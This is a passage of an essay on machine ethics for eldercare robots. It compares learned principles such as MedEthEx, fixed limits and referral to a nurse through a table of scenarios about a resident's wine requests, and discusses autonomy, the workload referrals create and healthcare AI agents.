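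The ethicist could fix this by deciding that the alcoholic's enjoyment is not really a benefit and scoring it as 0 or less. Or she could keep it as a benefit and add a duty to avoid encouraging dependence, which outweighs it. Either change would give the right verdict, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

A particularist will expect such problems never to end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives one reason for this pessimism, that brilliant philosophers throughout history have failed to find true moral principles that command wide agreement. But a medication robot only needs a principle that works for missed doses, not for all of morality, and missing an important pill is nearly always a reason to tell somebody. The objection is more serious for a robot that keeps people company all day, because it will meet far more varied situations.

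A system can also learn from whole cases without stating a principle. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could show how people might judge cases without principles. It does this using simple networks that classify moral cases, and it emphasises "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity. MedEthEx's four clauses are surveyable. A language model comes closer to what a particularist might want because it can respond to every detail in a description, but nobody can survey what it has learned.

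### A principle, a fixed limit or a nurse

The table below returns to the fourth glass of wine to compare a learned principle with the alternatives. The learned principle is MedEthEx's rule, which the robot uses to choose between bringing the wine and questioning the request. The fixed limit is three glasses an evening, and none with certain medicines. Under referral, the robot messages a nurse about every request after the third glass.

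| Situation | Learned principle | Fixed limit | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is at a long birthday dinner and the wine has barely affected her | Bring it | Refuse | The nurse agrees, after a delay |
| Her new sleeping pills make alcohol dangerous, and she doesn't know | Question the request, if the robot knows about the pills | Refuse | The nurse explains the danger |
| She is dying, and the wine comforts her and can do her no further harm | Bring it | Refuse, unless someone has changed the limit | The nurse agrees, after a delay |
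| She has been drinking heavily since her husband died | Bring it, if the robot records the request as fully autonomous | Refuse, without finding out why | The nurse may recognise the cause and visit her |

The fixed limit is the easiest to test, and it works well with the sleeping pills, where a mistake could kill her. It works badly for her at the birthday dinner and at the end of her life. The principle does better in both of those situations, but it can fail to account for her grief because no perception represents it. The nurse probably does best in all four situations.

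Referring decisions to staff takes time. If one nurse is responsible for 40 residents, and each resident has a robot that refers five decisions a day to her at two minutes each, she will spend 400 minutes on them, most of an eight-hour shift. The Andersons and Poulsen both justify care robots by citing the shortage of human carers, so a robot that referred everything would defeat its purpose.

Telling a nurse may also wrong the patient. The Andersons' eldercare robot scores notifying an overseer as −2 on autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. They define a violation of autonomy as interference with someone's plan of action, and wanting the nurse not to know is only a preference. They would object if staff responded by taking away a privilege the patient planned to use, unless she had given informed consent beforehand. Consent is a sensible safeguard, but their definition seems too narrow. A woman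 who doesn't want her daughter to know how much she drinks has a legitimate complaint if the robot tells the daughter, whatever either of them planned to do.

A robot could combine all three, much as Poulsen's wheelchair puts safety limits on the user's freedom. It would never bring alcohol to someone taking the dangerous pills. It would use a principle for ordinary requests and call the nurse if the resident's drinking changed suddenly or it couldn't tell how autonomous her decision was. Winfield's experiment is a reason to keep the safety limits in a separate part of the system, so that a change to the principle could not disable them.

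AI agents make this choice more urgent. In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp (2026) define these as generative AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks under limited human oversight. Healthcare organisations already use them to support diagnosis, triage and appointment scheduling, and pressure to reduce administrative costs makes them attractive. This strengthens the Andersons' claim that machines will take ethically significant actions whether or not anyone gives them principles. But the pressure to reduce costs also discourages referring cases to a nurse, since each referral reduces the saving.

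Stroud and Sharp also expect agents to help with ethics consultations, for example by summarising records, drafting notes or giving a second opinion. They mention the proposed Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory framework, which applies several ethical frameworks to the same case. This could reveal disagreements that a single learned principle would hide, although someone would still have to decide between the frameworks.

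One concern is whether a documentation agent will capture subtle points of agreement and disagreement in a discussion about the goals of a patient's care. Referral to a doctor depends on this, because a busy doctor may read only the agent's summary. If a patient said "no more treatment, I suppose" and the summary records a clear refusal, the doctor will base the decision on a certainty the patient did not express.
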